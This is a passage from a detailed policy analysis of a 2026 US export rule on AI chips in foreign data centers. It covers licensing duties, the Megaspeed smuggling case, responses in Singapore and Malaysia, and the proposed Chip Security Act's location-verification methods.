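The manufacturer's duties continue when it ships. According to another analysis, in the National Law Review (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. This makes it hard for the operator to claim that it didn't know about the limit.

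In these checks, the supplier examines the data center's customers, with whom it has no contract. It may never meet the Chinese-owned business that rents the chips, and it depends on the operator to describe that business accurately. If the operator gives convincing false answers, the supplier may have met its obligations while BIS still has the wrong information.

### Chips already in data centers

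The operator of a data center that was already above the limit when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue the service. An application filed in the last week may be too late, because the license must be granted by the deadline. Separately, Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments that were already on their way.

It is less clear what happens to an operator that ignores the deadline. Under the rule, the operator will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the legal prohibition that the license would lift. In the Johor example, renting out the 758th chip in December is a change of use, which BIS can treat as a transfer. If the Chinese company had been renting 2,000 chips since 2024, the law would have changed on 19 November but the use of the chips would not, so BIS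 would have no change of use to treat as a transfer.

The threat of future restrictions is still serious for an operator that plans to buy new chips every year or two. BIS can notify particular companies by letter that they need licenses to ship to that operator, or it can put the operator on the Entity List. An operator that has enough chips and a long contract with a Chinese customer has less to lose, at least until it needs replacement parts.

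### Licenses for five countries and the American exemption

The second part of the rule restricts where chips can go, regardless of how their owners use them. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a license to send AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone may send the chips on to China or another restricted user. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

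The Malaysian operator therefore needs its supplier to obtain a license for every new H100, even if it has no Chinese customers. When BIS reviews an application, it considers American security and foreign policy, how well the host country's export controls work, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An honest operator can be refused chips because of its government's record. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements or a lower status under American export law.

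Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives a monthly report. Katten's summary says the recipients must file the reports, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both say the supplier must. The supplier also seems more likely because the reports cover the details of each sale: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product's name, stock number, control classification and TPP, the quantity, and the date.

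The supplier may be a foreign company. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sends servers from Taiwan to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, it is reexporting AI chips and has to make sure the US government receives the report. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a company that shipped on Monday, 30 November would have to report the next day. It would need to collect the details, including the ultimate parents, before shipping.

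### Foundries and Israeli designers

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it, perhaps through another company, as happened with the Huawei processor in 2024. The third part of the rule makes this harder by removing two of the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. The change applies to designers that are based in, or have a parent company from, the countries BIS considers risky, including the five newly controlled ones. The same limits apply to outside packaging companies.

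A foundry or packaging company now needs a license to deliver a designer's AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized." BIS clears approved designers individually. Authorized designers qualify partly by having their headquarters in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups that the United States trusts on export controls.

Israel is outside those two groups. Suppose a start-up in Tel Aviv designs an AI processor, TSMC makes it, and the first customer is in Germany. TSMC needs a license to send the chip to Germany unless BIS has approved the start-up by name, though it could send the same customer a comparable American design without one. If the license delayed the shipment by a few months, the start-up could lose its place in TSMC's schedule and perhaps its customer.

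BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. That explains the treatment of Chinese designers and of companies that might act for them. It is a weaker reason for delaying an established Israeli company. The effect on Israel seems to result more from BIS's use of existing country groups than from evidence about Israeli designers. BIS can reduce that effect by approving companies quickly.

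### Who must tell whom

The rule creates several information duties. Foundries that make chips for authorized designers already had a reporting duty under BIS's *15 CFR Part 743*, which contains special reporting requirements. Part 743 also still has a section on post-delivery inspections of high-performance computers, the subject of the 1998 controls.

| Who | What | When | To whom | If they fail |
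|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to a US-headquartered recipient in the five countries | Report on the parties, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date | First business day of the next month | BIS | The exemption does not apply, so the shipment needs a license |
| Supplier relying on the recommender exemption | Online report on the arrangement | When it uses the exemption | BIS | The exemption does not apply |
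| Supplier to any foreign data center | Records of the data center's customer checks, including ownership and control | Before shipping, then kept on file | BIS, if it asks | BIS can presume knowledge of a restricted use |
| Foreign data center operator | Information about its customer checks | When a supplier needs it | The supplier | The supplier must resolve the doubt or get a license |
| Supplier shipping without a license | Notice about later changes of use and customer checks | With each transaction | The recipient | A breach of the regulations |
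| Data center above the limit before publication | License application | In time to have a license by 17 February 2027 | BIS | "Future export restrictions" |
| Foundry making advanced chips for authorized designers | Report on that production | As the older reporting section requires | BIS | A breach of the regulations |

BIS has posted instructions for the exemption reports on its website under the heading "Exclusion Note Submission". It warns that the instructions may change and tells companies to check the page for updates. A company that builds its reporting system around the first version may therefore have to rebuild it.

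The general penalties of American export law also apply. Failing to make a required report or keep a required record is a violation. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, the government can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For willful violations, courts can impose fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years. These penalties are harder to enforce against a company with no people or property in the United States, but BIS can also cut off such a company's supply of chips.

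Under the customer-check duty, a foreign data center gives information to its supplier, which must be able to give it to BIS. The U.S. government does not have to order a German or Malaysian company to report to it, because the company has to answer its supplier's questions to get chips. This avoids the most direct form of the conflict that arose over the Soviet pipeline in 1982, when the United States ordered European companies to break contracts. But a data center may still lose its supply if local law prevents it from disclosing customer information.

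The duties will give BIS more information about some countries than others. For the five countries, it will receive either a license application or a monthly report covering almost every new shipment. For Germany or Japan, it will usually receive nothing unless it asks a supplier for records or a company seeks the recommender exemption. The monthly reports count deliveries, so they cannot show whether a data center still has its chips. The inventories that the Diffusion Rule would have required could have shown this.

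### Whether BIS had the power

The Export Control Reform Act lets the executive branch control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The main legal question is whether the Act covers renting out a chip's computing power when the customer does not receive the chip.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. On this view, the November rule is another end-use control. It restricts one more use of a controlled chip, and it does not matter that the owner earns money from that use by selling a service. The regulations already treated a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer.

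This is harder to accept because BIS told cloud companies for years that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to foreign adversaries' remote use of American technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale argues that BIS apparently supported the bill on the premise that it needed a change in the statute, and doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

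The bill is suggestive evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, and the House vote shows that many members support the policy. A new statute could give BIS firmer authority in future, but it wouldn't make the agency's interpretation of the old one correct. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

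BIS's argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center, knowing that the data center will rent them to a Chinese company, because the shipment is an export and its license depends on its purpose. The argument is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and assigns to another customer. It is weakest for a data center whose arrangements have not changed since before the rule, which may be why BIS threatened future restrictions in that case without naming a present violation.

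BIS also said that the 2023 test "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that Chinese companies receive, and that companies that violated it should voluntarily disclose the violations. The National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect made the prohibition retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data center deployments "contestable". A defender of BIS could answer that its old advice concerned companies selling computing services, whereas the 2023 test concerned suppliers sending chips for a Chinese company's benefit. That distinction is reasonable, but BIS did not draw it clearly at the time, and its May 2026 guidance on the same test would have been an obvious place to do so.

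Voluntary disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but a supplier that discloses a sale from 2024 may be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognize. Going to court first would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency rules. A supplier would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, or wait to defend itself in an enforcement case.

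### Confidentiality, cost and American cloud companies

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and many are likely to complain about confidentiality. A data center's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and its server supplier may also sell to them. Privacy law may also cover the names of individual owners. BIS can reply that it wants to know who owns and controls the customers and does not need to see their data. The information requested in the note is about the data center's checks, so a summary or an auditor's statement may be acceptable instead of a full list. Confidentiality is harder to protect when an operator must find out whether a customer is training a model for someone else, because the operator then has to ask about the customer's own clients and work.

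The rule burdens even companies with no Chinese business. The limit of 12 million TPP reduces the number of licenses that BIS must issue, but a data center far below the limit still has to convince its suppliers that it is. Holland & Knight describes a significant new burden on companies throughout the supply chain, and Katten advises businesses that finance data centers to review them too. A large cloud company can add these questions to its existing checks, while a small operator may need outside lawyers to trace the ownership of a few customers. BIS could reasonably answer that exporters have always had to investigate warning signs, and that exempting small operators from checks would show Chinese companies where to rent. It could still reduce the burden by publishing a standard form or accepting one audit for all of an operator's suppliers.

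The rule also favors American cloud companies in the five countries. A Malaysian operator must wait for a license to order the same servers that an American company's Malaysian subsidiary can order with only a monthly report. The delay matters because customers want the newest chips quickly. BIS has a plausible security reason for the difference, since it can investigate and punish an American parent far more easily than a foreign company. The advantage applies only to obtaining chips. Section 744.24 has no exception for American operators, so the American subsidiary also needs a license to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company.

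That reply does not cover data centers in the United States. The new control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. The National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not restrict renting from an American site. A Chinese company that has to give up 2,000 H100s in Johor could therefore try to rent the same number in Texas without needing a license under this rule. American authorities can inspect a site in Texas more easily, but the rule doesn't require the site's operator to check who the customers are or to report them.

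## How Singapore, Malaysia and other host countries responded

BIS can deny chips to a data center in Johor, but it has no police powers there. It depends on the operator's honesty and on local officials to learn whether the chips are still in the building and who uses them, and conduct that violates American law may be legal under local law. Well before the November 2026 rule, Singapore and Malaysia had to decide how much to help BIS, partly because of a company called Megaspeed.

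### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing power. It took its current name in March 2023 and grew into the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted AI chips to China. Singapore's police and customs service opened their own inquiry in February 2025, suspecting that Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports the Home Affairs Ministry as saying that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the police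 want to know whether the servers then went to an undeclared destination.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American law. It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Part of its defense may depend on where the chips are, because shipping them to China required an American license, while renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia generally did not until November 2026.

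In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a US government statement reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. On 24 June BIS officers checked goods, documents and end use at Megaspeed in Singapore as part of a post-shipment verification. According to the US statement, this was a joint visit with Singaporean law enforcement, but Singapore's ministry calls it a voluntary check and says it was the first sign it had of American interest in the company. The police interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, that day and took her passport. By Singapore's account, the two governments had been investigating the same company for four months without sharing information. The inspection in Singapore could check only the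 paperwork for servers that had already gone to Malaysia.

Singapore's police then asked the US authorities to intervene after Supermicro, the American server maker, cooperated only to a limited degree with their request for records. The ministry says it has received "limited information or assistance", according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro with helping to smuggle AI chips to China, which could explain why American officials were reluctant to share evidence. Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues,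 but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

In October 2025, Singapore police said they were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, had broken local laws. The US Commerce Department was also reported to be examining whether the company had helped China evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This standard is much lower than proof that diversion happened, and BIS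 did not identify the chips or their recipients. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financing arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing, as Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports.

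Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that Megaspeed's listing lacked the footnote BIS usually includes to extend restrictions to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument on AI chips, because the advanced computing direct product rule already covers them worldwide. The omission could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data center needs.

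### Singapore's line between helping and enforcing

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. Singapore's law on strategic goods follows multilateral agreements, and ministers say the country has no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral controls. A company can therefore break the American chip rules without breaking Singapore's export law.

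Lying to a supplier can be prosecuted as fraud in Singapore. In a case separate from Megaspeed's, prosecutors accuse officers of the Aperia group of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025. In July 2026 the police announced further charges against individuals and the investigation's first charges against companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). The police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a willful violation of American export law.

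When the case began, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, called it independent and unrelated to American controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He is legally right, since the offense is fraud. But suppliers have to ask who will use a server largely because American export law makes them responsible for knowing. By punishing false answers, Singapore makes the American system more reliable without adopting its list of controlled chips or restricted customers.

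Singapore is also more open to American inspectors than China was in 1998. In The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Wong says that the government tracks how advanced chips are deployed in Singapore's data centers and can arrange for US officials to check them. On 24 November he said the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to the newspaper's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

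Few of the chips sold through Singapore are delivered there. In early 2025 Nvidia attributed about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but a minister told parliament that this figure is based on where customers are billed, as CNA reported in *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. A multinational company's Singapore office may pay for servers that are shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in a third country. Physical deliveries to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue and went mostly to large companies and the government.

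Nvidia billed 22 percent of its worldwide revenue to Singapore, but the chips it shipped there accounted for less than 1 percent, so more than 95 percent of the purchases billed there, by value, went elsewhere. Centralized billing is common, and the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But the gap means that Singapore tracks only a very small part of the trade its companies arrange, and it would not have tracked the servers in the Megaspeed inquiry once they reached Malaysia. Wong has acknowledged that Singapore lacks full information about where such chips end up.

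Tracking a chip's location does not identify its remote users, even when the chip is in Singapore. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told reporters on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He also praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers. Two weeks earlier, Washington had named Singapore as a diversion risk. The two governments have agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore, but the license requirement remains.

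### Malaysia's permits and disclosure rules

Malaysia's first step, after pressure from Washington, was to require a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. This rule has applied since July 2025. Malaysia does not require a license to import the chips, and until November 2026 it did not ask data centers who their end users were, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

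| Stage | Malaysian requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Import | No license; data centers to declare how many US-controlled processors they bring in | Announced in November; legislation expected in 2027 |
| Operation | Data centers to disclose their electricity use | Announced in November; legislation expected in 2027 |
| Customers | No earlier duty to disclose end users | The trade ministry is gathering information |
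| Export, transit and transshipment | Permit for high-performance AI chips of US origin | In force since July 2025 |

Exit permits are of limited use without entry records, because honest exporters apply for them but customs officers cannot tell that a smuggler's chips are missing if nobody recorded their arrival. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of Nvidia chip buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

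BIS will soon have much of that list from license applications and monthly reports. Malaysia may not see it, because license applications are normally confidential and Singapore has already had trouble getting information for a criminal inquiry. BIS could therefore know more about the chips in Johor than the Malaysian government does.

Johari announced Malaysia's own disclosure duty on 12 November, a few days before the American rule. Data centers will have to report their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. Johari said the government also needs to know each site's operator and location. The duty will cover only processors subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present a data center bill to parliament in 2027 if the government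 approves it, so the trade ministry is collecting information in the meantime.

Customer information will be the hardest to get. Most operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, notes that colocation operators may not know who uses the machines. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own servers. Speedmatrix was such a tenant, according to the ministry's account in *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A duty that applied only to the building's owner could miss the company renting out the chips.

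Electricity figures provide a rough check, since a site that declared thousands of processors but used very little power would look suspicious. They cannot give an accurate count on their own, because power use also depends on the type of chip, the workload and cooling. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give model and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could ship some of its chips elsewhere and replace them with cheaper ones.

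Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix changed within two weeks. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company and could not see which law would apply if it had bought the processors for its own use in data centers. The next day his ministry said that it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. By 24 November he was describing a verification exercise with other agencies.

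After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia said it would tell data center operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the Entity List, which does not stop a landlord from renting a building to a listed company. Malaysian operators have good reason to comply, since they will need licenses of their own and BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a warning sign. Johari has also said the restrictions on the seven companies may be temporary.

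### The cost to Malaysia

Malaysia approved data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. That was more than a third of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

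Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. In mid-November, banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped and that they expected delays of up to six months. Shares in YTL Power, whose group is an Nvidia cloud partner, fell by an eighth in a week as investors wondered how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Later that month, news organizations reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Singapore's deputy prime minister could not confirm this, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026).

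The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated on 19 November that the restrictions could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This worst case assumed that data center operations would be disrupted for six months and that developers would postpone 25 percent of the capacity under construction. The estimated loss is small for an economy that grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. One likely reason is that data centers import their most expensive equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. But CIMB's scenario covers only a delay. If BIS refused licenses to serve large Chinese customers, operators would have to find other tenants for a lot of space, which could take much longer than six months.

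Malaysian operators would bear most of the loss, since American cloud companies are exempt from the license requirement for new chips. Nvidia already asks its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. A partner that does so stays below the share at which BIS considers a Chinese customer a data center's primary user, but can still far exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP.

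### Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and Israel

Thai and Indonesian officials have fewer legal tools. Thailand has not fully implemented its system for controlling strategic goods, and Indonesia has only scattered customs and trade laws instead of a dedicated system, according to Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. A company that re-exports an AI chip from Indonesia may therefore face no clear penalty there. Thailand has more investment at stake than its lower profile suggests, having attracted $9 billion for data centers in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $4 billion for Malaysia, according to UN figures. The obvious response for both governments would be an export control law that BIS could count in their favor when it reviews licenses.

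Brazil's inclusion on the list is harder to explain, because most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* points out that BIS has not published its reasons for naming each of the five countries. Brazilian officials therefore cannot tell from the public record what they would have to change to get off the list.

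Israel is not one of the five. Its main problem is the new restriction on its chip designers, and stricter rules for data centers in Israel would not solve that. The Israeli government would have to persuade BIS to approve designers quickly or to change the country groups that decide which designers qualify automatically.

### Adopting American monitoring or protecting access

Some of Malaysia's measures suggest that host states are writing American monitoring into their own rules. Its permits apply to American chips, and its planned disclosure duty applies to processors under American export controls. If BIS adds a chip to its list, Malaysian data centers will presumably have to declare it, even if no Malaysian official has judged it dangerous. Johari has also said that American authorities can ask his government to confirm what operators report.

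But the same choice of chips also fits a government that mainly wants to keep its supply. If Malaysia wanted to monitor AI hardware for its own reasons, it would want to count Huawei's processors too, but Johari has said that the duty will not cover them. A data center that used only Chinese chips would have to declare only its electricity use. Johari has also told operators that chips outside the American restrictions "are fine" and urged them to go ahead with their projects. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the country would comply with whatever rules "the relevant country" sets, which suggests a wish to keep buying chips more than agreement with the policy.

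Singapore's fraud prosecutions and tracking of local chips serve its own interest in a reputation for honest business, and it has kept its distance from the American list. But its offer to let American officials do their own enforcement gives Washington direct on-site access, which a new Singaporean reporting law might not.

On balance, the evidence suggests that host countries are complying narrowly to protect their access to chips, although even this requires a good deal of new monitoring. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, says that linking licenses to a country's own export controls raises Washington's expectations of governments in the region, though it does not formally delegate enforcement to them. Malaysia cannot meet those expectations until it knows who imports the chips. Once it has registers of chips and customers, a later government could use them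 for other purposes, such as planning electricity supply or taxing data centers.

Companies will find it harder to do business with both the United States and China. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote Greg Poling of CSIS, who says Washington's message is that companies wanting high-end American chips cannot have any Chinese customers. That overstates the rule, which allows rentals below the limit and lets operators apply for licenses above it. But cautious suppliers and banks may act as though the rule were that strict, and companies that drop Chinese customers too readily may face retaliation from Beijing.

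So far Malaysia has restricted the movement of chips and its dealings with a few named companies, which costs it little compared with what Chinese demand for computing power is worth. It will face a harder choice at the licensing deadline in February 2027. Malaysian officials could order an operator without a license to stop serving large Chinese customers, which would enforce an American policy at real cost to Malaysia's own industry. Or they could only pass on the American notice and leave the operator to take the risk, which is all Amir promised.

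## Tracking the location of exported chips under the Chip Security Act

The November 2026 rule and Malaysia's planned disclosure duty both depend on data center operators telling the truth. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass within weeks, would add physical checks. A company could send AI chips abroad only if it had some way to show that nobody had diverted them to China. In the most discussed version, the chip would reply to a signal, and the response time would show the maximum distance between the chip and the signal's source.

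### What the bill would require

The bill has become more flexible. The text introduced in May 2025 gave the secretary of commerce 180 days to require location verification for AI chips, while a version sent to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August allowed a year. The fullest recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) proposed on 28 June. Negotiators have since made small changes but had not published their text by 4 December.

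The June version covers chips in entry 3A090 of the control list and computers in related entries if companies design or market them for data centers. This includes the H100 and servers containing it, but not gaming cards, ordinary central processors or network switches. The requirement applies when someone exports or reexports a product or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been in a Johor data center since 2024 would not need a new mechanism unless its owner sold it, moved it abroad or changed its use.

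Each product must have a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this does not have to be part of the chip. The Commerce Department could choose among

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site,
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them securely or another organization the department considers reliable,
- location checks using signals from a trusted server, and
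- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reports. Under the June text, the department could require much less. It could vary the mechanism by region and company, so it might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Malaysia but require signals from a Malaysian-owned data center there. American-owned companies could face lighter duties, as with the monthly reports under the November rule.

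| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Recommend mechanisms to Congress, with a timetable for introducing them |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then once a year for three years | Report on whether chips need stronger mechanisms |

If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, exporters would have to comply by about the end of 2027. The later reports must examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, including their costs, effect on performance and any security weaknesses they introduce. The department could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of completing the study.

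The bill's duty to report suspected diversion has weakened. The August 2025 version required license holders to notify the government. In March 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, still described reporting credible information about possible diversion as mandatory. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a reporting duty. If the department included one, companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still outside China, or when they found evidence of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The department would also have to decide who must report.

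The June text would let the department record the location and current end user of every covered product abroad. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips. BIS could, for example, question a Malaysian security contractor about chips the contractor had guarded but never bought or sold. The bill requires the department to explain how its regulations would work in countries with privacy or data localization laws, but it has no provision for cases where local law forbids disclosing the information.

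The bill also requires the department to advise Congress on whether chips with these mechanisms could be exported to more countries or under looser controls. Either change might interest the five countries the November rule singled out.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The bill calls the signal method "ping-based location verification". The method relies on the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light.

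1. Before export, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret digital key that never leaves it. The verifier keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
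4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a device that holds that chip's key.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way:

200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km.

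The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delay. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km a second, in case someone has set up a faster radio link. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

This method is easy to use in Johor, which is just across a narrow strait from Singapore. A chip there can normally answer a Singapore server in a few milliseconds. The nearest part of mainland China or Hainan Island is almost 2,000 km away, and a signal would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip even at the speed of light in air, so a faster reply shows that the chip is not in either place. Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is only about 135 km away. Assuming the signal travels through fiber, a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.3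 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that.

The verifier learns much less from a slow reply, because a chip in Johor with a congested connection could take as long to answer as one in Shenzhen. Using several servers can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of each server that gets a quick reply, but a slow connection at the data center delays the replies to all of them. If a chip does not reply at all, its owner may have sold it to a smuggler, turned it off for repairs or put it on a network with no outside connection.

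A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is much harder. A computer in Johor could forward the server's number to a chip in Shenzhen, but the extra distance would delay the reply. To avoid that delay, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and put it on the Johor computer. The method therefore depends on keeping the key secret, and a key in ordinary software is easier to steal than one built into the silicon. Even if the method verified a chip's location perfectly, it could not show who was renting the chip over the internet.

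### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. In May 2026, the company presented it mainly as a tool for monitoring large groups of chips and making them run better (NVIDIA, 2026). A program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to an online service run by Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the system estimates the chips' locations from this data and from network delays.

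According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as well as Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But only the two newer generations have the cryptographic check that confirms a component is genuine and its configuration is unchanged. BIS would therefore have less reason to trust reports about H100s, many of which are already in foreign data centers.

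Customers could at first refuse to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defense against smuggling. In autumn 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, just before its executives testified in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. It also promised physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia had not announced any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

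Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center processors, which shows that it works as a business product. The figure does not show how often the software gets a location wrong or whether it could detect deliberate deception. It is also fairly small, since the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates imported would be about 130,000 processors at $35,000 each, a price that includes a share of the server cost. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would verify locations during BIS audits.

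### How many chips go missing

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to piece together reports about a secretive trade.

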